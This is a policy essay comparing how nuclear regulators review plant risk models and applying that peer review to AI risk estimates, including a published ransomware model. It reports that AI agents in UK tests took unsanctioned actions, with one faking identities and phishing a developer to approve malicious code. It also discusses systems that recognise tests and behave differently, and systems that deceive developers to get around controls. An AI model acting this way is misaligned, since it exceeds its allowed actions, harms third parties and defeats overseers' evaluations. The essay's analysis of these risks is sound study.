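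The committee's role is also shrinking. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum and send it only "novel or noteworthy" issues, and Part 53 no longer requires the agency to refer renewals of certified designs to it. A first application for an unfamiliar reactor ought to count as novel, but NRC managers will also have to recognise which questions within it are novel, and these may not be obvious. NuScale's boron problem looked at first like a detail of how a crew refills a vessel.

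## How other countries review plant risk models

In the United States, licensees of operating plants can mostly choose whether to rely on a PRA. They keep the working models themselves, and others in the industry review them. Finland's regulator has required PRAs since 1984 and holds a copy of each licensee's model. Regulators in Canada and the United Kingdom also have their own staff examine the models.

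| Country | Is a PRA compulsory? | What the regulator receives | Who reviews the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly voluntary for operating plants; new reactors need a PRA or, under Part 53, another systematic risk evaluation | A summary, plus any files the staff ask for | An industry team, then NRC staff for the parts a request depends on |
| United Kingdom | Inspectors expect one in a power reactor's safety case | For a new design, the models and supporting documents | The regulator's inspectors and contractors, by sampling |
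| Finland | Yes, for construction, operating and decommissioning licences | The working model and its documentation | Outside peer reviewers, then the regulator's staff in detail |
| Canada | Yes, through the licence | The reports and the computer model | The regulator's staff, in two stages |

### A model the regulator can run

The Finnish regulator, STUK, oversees five reactors at two sites. *Risk Informing Regulatory Oversight of Nuclear Facilities in Finland* (Soukki and Julin, 2024), written by two STUK staff members, explains that a licensee must have a Level 1 and Level 2 PRA covering all hazards and operating modes and update it every year. The licensees built their first models largely with their own engineers, so that the people running the plants would understand the risks. Vendors have built the models for newer plants.

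Because STUK has the model, its staff can change an assumption and see the effect. A Finnish reviewer who doubted the small plant's steam pump could immediately try a failure probability of 0.15, whereas an NRC reviewer would have to send the licensee a written question. In 1988 STUK began developing its own PRA software, partly for reviewing models. The NRC found it too expensive to run licensees' models, but it would have had to learn dozens of them, and Finland has only a handful.

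However, a copy of the licensee's model contains any mistakes the licensee made, so it does not provide an independent check. Soukki and Julin say STUK reviews the models in detail for this reason. For a construction or operating licence, STUK also requires an independent peer review of the data, the methods and how the analysts applied them.

Finnish licensees also have to use their PRAs for security, which the ASME/ANS standard doesn't cover. In vital area identification, analysts use the model's logic to find the rooms where sabotage could lead to core damage. They don't need to estimate how often anyone will attempt sabotage, so they avoid the main obstacle to including deliberate attacks in a PRA.

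STUK uses the models to decide how closely to examine equipment and documents, from a full review to none. Soukki and Julin acknowledge that risk information has so far tended to increase oversight, and that reducing oversight has been difficult. In the United States, licensees have used PRAs largely to ask for relief from requirements.

### Agreeing on the method first

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) sets its PRA requirements in *Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) for Reactor Facilities* (2022), known as REGDOC-2.4.2. It wrote the previous version, *REGDOC-2.4.2, Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) for Nuclear Power Plants*, to be included in plant licences, which makes a PRA a condition of operating. The Canadian industry has its own PRA standard, which draws on the ASME/ANS requirements.

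CNSC staff first check that the study as a whole is complete and consistent, and compare it with the regulator's requirements and with a PRA methodology the CNSC has already accepted. Accepting the methodology first should prevent some of the trouble American licensees had when NRC staff questioned new fire methods in the middle of licence reviews. It also means the regulator has to judge a method before seeing its results.

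Canadian licensees also publish summaries. Bruce Power's *Public Disclosure PSA Report 2024* (2025) describes the methods and results for the company's two stations in 14 pages. That is too short for anyone to check the model, but an American licensee's PRA and peer review report usually stay confidential.

France's technical safety body builds its own PRA models, as the NRC does with SPAR. Belgium's equivalent is Bel V. Claus, Delvax and colleagues (2024), who work at Bel V, say in *Recent PSA developments and use of PSA applications in Belgium* that it has continually encouraged licensees to develop and use PRAs.

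### Limits, targets and the duty to keep improving

In Finland, a new plant's CDF must be below 10 in a million per year. Its large release frequency, which counts late releases as well as early ones, must be below 0.5 in a million. For plants completed before the current rules, these figures are targets for the licensee to reach through continuing improvements. Soukki and Julin report that all the operating units now have a CDF below 10 in a million.

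The small plant from the first section has a CDF of 9 in a million from internal events, just within the Finnish limit. Adding the cabinet fire from the fire section would raise its CDF to about 12 in a million, which is over the limit. Its large early releases alone, at a little under 1 in a million, exceed the Finnish limit on large releases. It could not get a Finnish licence as a new plant, but in the United States it would be far below the NRC's usual ceilings of 100 in a million for CDF and 10 in a million for LERF.

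The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets its targets in terms of harm to people, and each target has two values. The higher is the basic safety level, which plants should at least meet. The lower is the basic safety objective, below which inspectors do not normally press for further improvement. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* (2024), gives the figures below, in events per million years.

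| Outcome | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents on the site kill a particular person living nearby | 100 | 1 |
| An accident at one facility gives someone off site more than 100 rem | 100 | 1 |
| An accident kills 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 10 | 0.1 |

(The guide appears to have swapped the column headings for the second row, which follows the pattern of the other two here.)

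British law requires licensees to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A licensee has to make an improvement unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit, and ONR notes that this duty can apply even when risk is already below the objective. A plant whose risk is between the two values can operate, but its licensee has to show that it has looked for further improvements and made the reasonable ones.

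A binding limit encourages analysts to find assumptions that keep the estimate below it. It also penalises honest work, since calculated risk tends to rise as analysts extend a model to more hazards. Finland reduces this problem by treating its limits as targets for older plants, so their licensees can add a missing hazard without putting the plant in breach. The British duty also helps, because licensees still have to look for improvements after slightly lowering their estimate. But the duty leaves more to the inspector's judgement, and licensees may find the outcome harder to predict.

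### The IAEA's guides and review missions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, publishes guidance that national regulators can adopt or adapt. Its guides for Level 1 and Level 2 are *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (SSG-3, 2024) and *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (SSG-4, 2025), both revised editions. They recommend ways to meet the IAEA's general requirements for safety assessment. SSG-3 is also meant to make PRAs technically consistent enough to support decisions about design and operation.

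The guides make recommendations but lack the graded supporting requirements that let a team score a model requirement by requirement. Regulators often use them together with the American standard. ONR refers its inspectors to both, and lists the 2022 edition of the ASME/ANS standard as a likely source of good practice. A British inspector can therefore work from a newer edition than the one the NRC endorses.

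The IAEA has no guide to Level 3 PRA. In a plan for one, the IAEA (2025) describes its only publication on the subject, a 1996 document, as neither a detailed procedure nor a full set of recommendations. Finland had no comments on the plan, but France objected that no IAEA standard requires a Level 3 PRA and that it is not common practice among member states, according to the comments collected in IAEA's *DS560 Draft DPP for the Safety Guide* (2025).

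The IAEA also organises reviews of individual PRAs at a country's request. These were long known as IPSART missions and are now part of its Technical Safety Review service. The IAEA assembles a small team of PRA specialists from other countries, who read the documentation and spend a week or two questioning the analysts. The team compares the model's scope, methods and data with IAEA guidance, considers whether the model suits its intended uses, and gives its hosts a report with recommendations.

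Foreign reviewers on an IAEA mission are less likely than an American peer review team to need the host's goodwill in their next job. But the IAEA cannot make anyone act on the mission's report, so the report's effect depends on the national regulator. A mission is also too short to check more than a sample of a large model.

### Three years on one British design

ONR can assess a reactor design in stages before the developer picks a site, through a process called generic design assessment. In 2013 it began assessing Hitachi-GE's UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. ONR's *Assessment of the response to RI-ABWR-0002* (2017) describes how the PRA nearly stopped the project, and ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2017) gives the final result.

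| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | ONR asks for a detailed programme for developing the PRA |
| December 2014 | Hitachi-GE submits its model of internal events at power |
| July 2015 | ONR declares the PRA a Regulatory Issue, which could block approval |
| September 2015 | Hitachi-GE submits the first part of a new PRA |
| March 2016 | ONR inspects Hitachi-GE's procedures for developing and using the model |
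| December 2016 | Hitachi-GE completes its main response |
| February 2017 | ONR's assessor recommends closing the issue |
| December 2017 | ONR publishes its assessment of the whole PRA |

At first Hitachi-GE supplied only a rough upper estimate of CDF, which might not have met ONR's expectations for a new reactor. ONR's assessor found shortfalls in every technical area reviewed in the December 2014 model. The documentation was incomplete and badly organised, and the assessor doubted the team's capability and quality assurance. ONR concluded that Hitachi-GE would need to improve significantly to produce a PRA worth assessing in the time available.

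ONR asked Hitachi-GE for a project plan, enough qualified people, quality assurance procedures and a properly documented model, but did not tell it which numbers to change. Hitachi-GE appointed a technical lead with international PRA experience and brought in more contractors. It also arranged an external peer review based on the ASME/ANS standard, and Horizon, the company that hoped to build the reactor, did its own review. *Insights from Internal Fire PSA of UK ABWR in Generic Design Phase* (Ishiwatari, Shiota and Guymer, 2018) reports that reviewers checked the fire model against the standard's 2013 addendum, which the NRC never endorsed.

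Once it had the new model, ONR sampled fault trees, event trees, data and supporting calculations from every technical area. The assessor chose the samples partly based on earlier shortfalls and the largest contributors to risk. ONR's human factors inspector led the review of human errors, and its severe accident inspector had some accident calculations repeated. Contractors did much of the detailed checking under ONR's supervision. The assessor also asked Hitachi-GE to rerun the model to see how much ONR's criticisms affected the estimated risk.

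The estimate for accidents killing 100 or more people was roughly 1 in a million per year, about a tenth of the basic safety level but still around ten times the basic safety objective. ONR therefore looked more closely at whether Hitachi-GE had done everything practicable to prevent large releases. It concluded that the PRA was adequate for this stage and had led to design improvements. It left eleven formal findings for a future licensee to resolve under its supervision, and a longer list of lesser shortfalls.

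The review took three years from the first model, and the Regulatory Issue alone was open for more than a year and a half. Much of that time was spent replacing an inadequate model, so the length of the review doesn't show how long a good one would take to review. ONR approved the design in December 2017, but Hitachi withdrew from the planned Welsh plant in 2020 and nobody has built the reactor in Britain.

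### How far the NRC should rely on peer review

Finland's regulator, STUK, requires peer review in addition to a detailed review by its own staff. In Britain, ONR's inspectors treat an acceptable peer review as one of many things to look for. The NRC treats it as a reason to look less closely at the base PRA, so a mistake shared by the industry's analysts and reviewers is more likely to go unnoticed in the United States. The pilot reviews of 2004 and 2005 found signs of such mistakes at several plants.

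Two facts weaken the British case as evidence against peer review. ONR found shortfalls in a model that outside specialists had already reviewed, but some of the eleven findings concern matters that only a future licensee can settle, such as operating procedures. The first model was much worse, but it predated the new peer review arrangements.

Regulators abroad also draw on the same small group of specialists. Jensen Hughes, the contractor that did most of ONR's detailed checking, also supplied most of the people on both sides of the Hope Creek review. In Britain the firm was working for the regulator, which removes one reason for leniency but doesn't help if the firm's analysts share a blind spot with the people they are reviewing.

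The NRC has too many plants and too few experienced staff to review every model as ONR reviewed this one. But it could examine a few models in depth each year, whether or not their licensees had a request pending. If its staff repeated the pilot's week-long review at one plant every three months, they would cover all 55 plants in about 14 years, and licensees and peer reviewers would know that the NRC might check their work.

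It is hard to establish whether such reviews would make the models more accurate, because core damage is too rare to show which country's estimates are right. A falling estimate of core damage frequency doesn't show that a model has become more accurate either. Soukki and Julin attribute Finland's lower figures to plant improvements, but caution that changes in the models have also affected the results over time.

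A more useful test would be to give the same model to a peer review team and to a regulator's reviewers, then compare the defects each group found. The NRC's pilot came closest, but it made that comparison at only one plant, and no regulator appears to have published a larger one. The accounts from Finland, Canada and Belgium come mostly from people who work for the regulators or their technical bodies, and they describe what reviewers are supposed to do in much more detail than the defects they have found.

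## Applying this review to AI developers' risk models

A nuclear peer review team starts with a finished model and a standard to grade it against. AI developers publish a good deal about the dangers of their systems, but the closest equivalents to a plant's PRA come mostly from researchers outside the companies. No standard exists yet for grading them.

### What there is to review at the end of 2026

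California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January, requires developers of the most powerful AI systems to publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified system. The report summarises the system's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments, much like the system cards that developers already publish. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists further duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of the systems.

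Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe the usual practice in such frameworks as an if-then rule, in which the developer applies a set of safeguards if a system reaches a threshold on tests of a dangerous capability. This resembles the NRC's deterministic approach. Murray and colleagues object that developers never measure the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it.

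The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for risk estimates, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it accepts a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and the estimate can be qualitative. One developer could submit "unlikely, high impact" and another a probability distribution of losses in dollars, and a reviewer could not compare them. The plant studies of the 1990s at least all produced a core damage frequency. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August and three weeks later sent leading developers formal requests about their security practices.

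Researchers have gone further than the law requires. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a workbook that helps an assessor trace how an AI system's features could lead to harm, then assign bands for likelihood and severity. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for quantitative limits on cyber risk, using Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities).

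Another approach is to ask experts to estimate the risks directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A reviewer can do little with these estimates because they contain no steps to check. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they always occurred together, it could be as low as 10%.

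In July, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks the developer's internal controls and compliance with the Act, and must have technical expertise in AI safety. The law also has rules on conflicts of interest and publication, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

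The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the developer's framework must cover the assessment of catastrophic risks. But DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a check of compliance with the law's section on frameworks. An auditor could confirm that a developer assessed a risk as promised without checking whether the estimate was sound. A nuclear peer review team does something similar when it examines a licensee's procedure for updating its model, but that is a small part of its work.

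California has begun to regulate who may sell audits, though it does not require them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws signed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405. Auditors who check developers' compliance with state law will have to register starting in 2029, and some can seek a higher state credential. The governor has brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year and is considering placing credentialed auditors inside the companies.

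Nationally, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that month and promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed standards for what they must test. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none had become law by late November (Tam 2026, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

### A model of a ransomware attack

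Murray and eight of the 19 co-authors worked at SaferAI, a research organisation. The team modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Their most fully documented model is of a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. In it, a criminal group of about ten people with about $1 million steals the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands payment.

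The analysts first estimated the risk without AI. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed the group had to succeed at every one. They treated the preparatory steps as certain to succeed.

| Attack step | Most likely probability | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a flaw in a public web application | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
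| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the important files and servers | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect sensitive data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep a channel open for sending commands | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the middle column gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. The analysts then needed the number of groups, how often each group tries, and the damage a successful attempt would cause.

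The estimate of the number of groups starts with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from a supplier. The assumptions are that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked smaller companies, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 groups, with a range from 1 to 40.

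They had three estimates of the number of attempts a group makes each year. A group's working hours would allow about 150, past successes implied 350, and the income needed to keep a group together implied 400. They chose 200, giving more weight to the first figure, with a range from 75 to 500. They estimated the average damage at about $0.8 million, of which $165,000 was ransom and the rest recovery costs. The total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year worldwide.

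To add AI to the model, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated what each number in the model would become if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each gave a best guess, a high and a low value, and a confidence level, then discussed the results with the others and estimated again.

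That was too slow to repeat for the other eight attacks, so the researchers prompted Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and had one human expert look for implausible answers. On the ransomware attack, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and dollar amounts were up to 70% lower, and they predicted a much smaller rise in total risk.

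At AI's October 2025 capabilities, the simulated experts' estimates imply a most likely loss of $103 million a year. The 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, about a 200-fold spread. If AI could solve every benchmark task, the most likely loss would be $196 million and the top of the range $2.9 billion. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

### The nuclear procedure, one step at a time

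A reviewer has to know what system the model describes and what counts as harm. The harm is defined clearly enough as dollars lost per year to one type of crime. The system is less clearly defined, because the model describes any AI with a certain level of skill, not one company's product with its safeguards in place. A regulator judging a release would want to know how much that release increases risk, just as the NRC looks at the increase from a longer diesel repair. If criminals could already download an equally capable system, the increase might be close to zero. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that attackers get past a product's safeguards, but they left this factor out because determined attackers can currently get past most of them.

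Nuclear reviewers also check the list of accidents that a risk model covers. Murray and colleagues chose their nine attacks from combinations of attacker, target and method, and favoured combinations that had occurred before. This approach leaves out attacks that only AI makes possible, and they acknowledge that a completely new threat would need a different one. Wisakanto and colleagues start from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, much as the NRC asks designers of new reactors to survey hazards before consulting existing lists.

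A list based on past events can miss new kinds of incident, such as one in July 2026. Wright reports that AI agents in cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and sent phishing emails to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. All nine of the 2025 attacks begin with a human criminal or a state, so none covers an incident that an AI agent starts.

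**Failure data** are much scarcer for AI than for diesel generators. Criminals do not publish their failed attacks, and companies often hide successful ones. No data connect benchmark scores to success in real attacks, so the researchers relied on expert judgement. Controlled trials that compare attackers with and without AI would help, but they are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one for state espionage. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including those in which a system deceives its developer to get around safety controls. These reports may eventually supply some evidence, as licensees' event reports do for the NRC's study of near misses.

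**Agreed good practice** is missing too, since analysts have not settled on any method of AI risk modelling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still treats how to combine test results, usage data and incident reports in one model as an open question. A reviewer would face the same problem as the NRC's fire specialists in 2011, who received new methods faster than anyone could agree on them.

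**Qualified peers** are scarce because reviewers need to understand both AI and the kind of harm in question. Only about one in five of the experts Murray and colleagues approached took part. California's independence rules look stricter than the nuclear industry's 2018 draft guide. An auditor may not have a financial interest that could impair its objectivity, evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. But these rules govern compliance audits, and the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, have warned that companies could capture the audit system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

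**Access** is the step where AI comes closest to the nuclear arrangement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says an Illinois developer must give its auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions. Reviewers can also run an AI system thousands of times, which nobody can do with a reactor, but this lets them check only the ransomware model's benchmark scores. The rest of the model describes criminals and their victims, whom reviewers cannot inspect as they would a plant.

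**Control of changes** would need an equivalent of the nuclear distinction between maintaining a risk model and upgrading it. Entering a new benchmark score into the ransomware model is like refreshing failure data. Giving the AI system new tools, or letting it work unattended, looks like an upgrade because it could allow kinds of attack that the model doesn't include. California's phrase "substantially modified" is similarly open to interpretation. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a harder problem, which is that a developer can alter an AI system's behaviour by further training, and an advanced system might alter itself. They compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

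**Staff** would be short on both sides. For the ransomware attack alone, nine experts each had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, or 900 in total. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of AI models are now large enough to fall under the state laws, but that analysts expect about 30 in 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The NRC oversees 55 plants and struggled with about 25 fire applications at once.

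**An independent model** is the one part of this review that AI already has, though its regulators haven't asked for it. The nine SaferAI models come from outside the developers, and a regulator could adapt them to question a company's figure, as the NRC does with its SPAR models. They are less independent than they look, because eight of them rely on experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a developer's own product. Its performance on Cybench also set the level that Murray and colleagues treated as current, so it was estimating how much a system as capable as itself would help criminals. On the one attack that both considered, its estimates were lower than those of the human experts. That doesn't prove bias, but a nuclear reviewer would not let a vendor's product estimate its own effect on risk without a check.

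### Deliberate misuse and behaviour under test

The main nuclear standard excludes sabotage, but AI risk models cannot, because much of their purpose is to assess misuse. Ordinary cyber crime is at least common enough for analysts to estimate roughly how many criminals there are. Even so, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that attackers constantly adapt to new defences, so models built on past data quickly become obsolete. Murray and colleagues also left out most of the ways defenders might respond.

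Analysts can sometimes avoid counting attackers, as Finnish licensees do when they use a PRA's logic to find the rooms a saboteur could exploit. The ransomware model gives an expected loss per attempt of 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $51,000. A reviewer can use that figure to see which safeguards would reduce the damage most, without knowing how many groups exist. A regulator cannot work out the yearly risk from it alone.

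A separate problem is that some AI systems may recognise a test and behave differently, which would make the test data less reliable. A diesel generator has no way to detect whether a start is a test or an emergency, so 120 test starts are evidence about the next real one. The difficulties of assessing AI that Wisakanto and colleagues list include capabilities that appear only in deployment and a system's reasoning about its own situation.

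If a developer tests a system 3,000 times without seeing it misbehave, and the tests are like real use, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks. But if the system recognises nine in ten of the tests as tests, and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 300 count and the limit rises to once in 100. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about real use. Running more tests won't solve this, so a reviewer should ask how the developer knows what fraction the system recognised. Nuclear reviewers asked something similar about portable generators that crews had run only under light load, but it is much simpler to measure how much a light load helps a generator.

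### Peer reviewing the ransomware estimate

Nuclear reviewers could grade the ransomware model today using their own categories. The grades below are illustrative and cover only this one attack.

| Topic | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of attacker, target and harm | Category II | Clear limits, with reasons for each |
| Steps needed for success | Category I | Every step either succeeds or fails, although a partly successful attack also does damage |
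| Number of attempts | Not met | Units and success rate are inconsistent |
| Probability of each step | Category I | Mostly judgement, supported by general surveys |
| Links between steps | Not met | Unclear whether the data fit victims already breached |
| Effect of AI | No grade yet | New method that needs its own review |
| Uncertainty | Category II | Ranges for every input |
| Documentation | Category II | Sources and reasoning open to the public |

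The team would then write findings.

1. The analysts convert past successes into attempts by assuming that about 10% of attempts succeed, but their own model gives 6.4%. With 6.4%, the estimate from past successes rises from 350 to about 550 a year and the estimate from income rises from 400 to about 625. Both are above the top of the analysts' range, which is 500. They should use one success rate throughout.

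2. Most of the records count successes per affiliate. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates and 2,500 victims over four years, or about three a year for each affiliate. The analysts define an affiliate as the whole group but read the records as three or four successes per person, then multiply by ten. If the count is per person, each group succeeds about 35 times a year and the total loss is $280 million. If it is per group, the loss is $28 million. The published model implies about 13 successes.

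3. The analysts asked for the probability of each step given success at the one before, which is correct. But the supporting data often describe smaller companies in general. Suppose half the companies have weak security, so that attackers run code 80% of the time and then gain administrator rights 90% of the time. For the other half, the figures are 20% and 50%. The averages are 50% and 70%, the same as in the model, and they multiply to 35%. The true chance of completing both steps is 41%, because the companies already breached are mostly the weak ones. This is the mistake that analysts make when they multiply average failure rates for similar diesels.

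4. The $102 million comes from multiplying the most likely values, as the analysts say. Several of the ranges stretch much further up than down, so the average loss is higher. A rough calculation, using the analysts' own formula for averages and treating the ends of each range as its limits, gives about $160 million. A regulator comparing the estimate with a limit would need the average.

5. The link between benchmark scores and criminal success is a newly developed method. The analysts use scores on Cybench's puzzles to predict the size of the ransom, and they concede that the two are probably not closely related. Specialists should review the method separately before anyone relies on its results.

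The team would also suggest fixing an inconsistency in the estimated number of groups. The analysts assumed that 29% get in through software flaws when calculating the best estimate, but 32% when calculating the range. Using 29% for both lowers the top of the range from about 40 to 36, which hardly matters.

The analysts have a good answer to the second finding. They scaled up their ten groups' ransom income to the whole population of ransomware criminals, assuming that all of them earn about the same, and got roughly $600 million a year. Recorded payments in 2024 were $813 million. Assuming 35 successes per group gives $1.7 billion, and assuming 3.5 gives about $170 million, so the published estimate is closer to the record than either alternative. A reviewer could accept the estimate for ransom payments but still leave the finding open, because the check does not cover recovery costs, which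 make up about four fifths of the damage.

### Grading the reasoning before the numbers

The team found most of these defects without any data on AI-assisted attacks, using only the written reasoning and some arithmetic. That is the best argument for adapting nuclear peer review. A standard could require analysts to define their units, use the same value for a quantity throughout and state where each probability came from, long before anyone can show that the final number is right. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing figures because specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. They also published their full reasoning for this attack, which gave outsiders more to check than nuclear licensees usually provide.

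The NRC's experience supports starting early, since its phased approach accepted incomplete models and raised the requirements as standards appeared. But engineers had already been building this kind of risk model for decades, and the NRC kept its deterministic rules in force while it phased in the standards. AI has nothing as well established to fall back on if a risk model turns out to be wrong.

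A good grade could also mislead, because it would not confirm a model's figures, just as the NRC's acceptance of the 1990s plant studies did not confirm theirs. A developer whose risk model passed a review of its documentation might present the result as evidence that its system was safe. Reviewers would have to state plainly that they had assessed the developer's argument and had not measured how dangerous the system was.

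### False precision, missing accidents and fast change

Much of the case against relying on these methods comes from their developers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that, where historical data are scarce or missing, analysts should estimate in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than seek precise probabilities. Bands would make the findings above easier to sort. The confusion between people and groups could change the total by a factor of ten, which would put it in a different band, while the slip over 32% and 29% could not.

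But the published estimate of $102 million is almost exactly on the boundary between two bands, so a small change in the estimate could move it into a different band. Bands are also too coarse for the decisions the NRC makes with a PRA. A safeguard that halved the risk would often leave a system in the same band, so the developer would get no credit for it. A regulator could use bands to decide which risks need attention first, but not to decide whether a small increase is acceptable.

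*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that analysts cannot list all the possible catastrophes. It proposes having one group write detailed scenarios and an independent group estimate their likelihood and cost, which should at least stop people from overrating their own scenarios. The paper concedes that this does not remove the deep uncertainty.

Core damage is also too rare to check against a record, so the absence of AI catastrophes does not by itself rule out a PRA. But nuclear analysts can estimate the probability of a rare accident from how often pumps and valves fail, because those failures are common enough to count. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that modern AI systems do not divide into parts with known failure rates. For ransomware, the yearly total of payments is a partial substitute, which is why the second finding had an answer. No such total exists for the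 catastrophes that most concern lawmakers, so a review would be weakest on the risks for which the laws most need it.

The objection with the clearest evidence is that AI changes too quickly for this kind of review. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says that in less than a year the threat went from AI helping individual attackers to autonomous agents carrying out complex attacks. In May 2024 a leading model solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and by October 2025 the best score that Murray and colleagues used was 55%. The NRC's endorsed standard for operating plants dates from 2009, and an AI standard that old would be useless.

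Murray and colleagues reply that their method allows for progress, because analysts can enter a new benchmark score without consulting the experts again. This works only until AI systems solve every task, because the benchmark then can't measure further improvement. The method also assumes that criminals will keep attacking in the same way, but some ransomware groups have already stopped encrypting data and now only steal it. A standard would therefore need to separate its rules about particular benchmarks and methods, which might last a year, from its rules about sound reasoning. For example, the requirement to say whether a count refers to a person or a group would not need revising when the next system came out.
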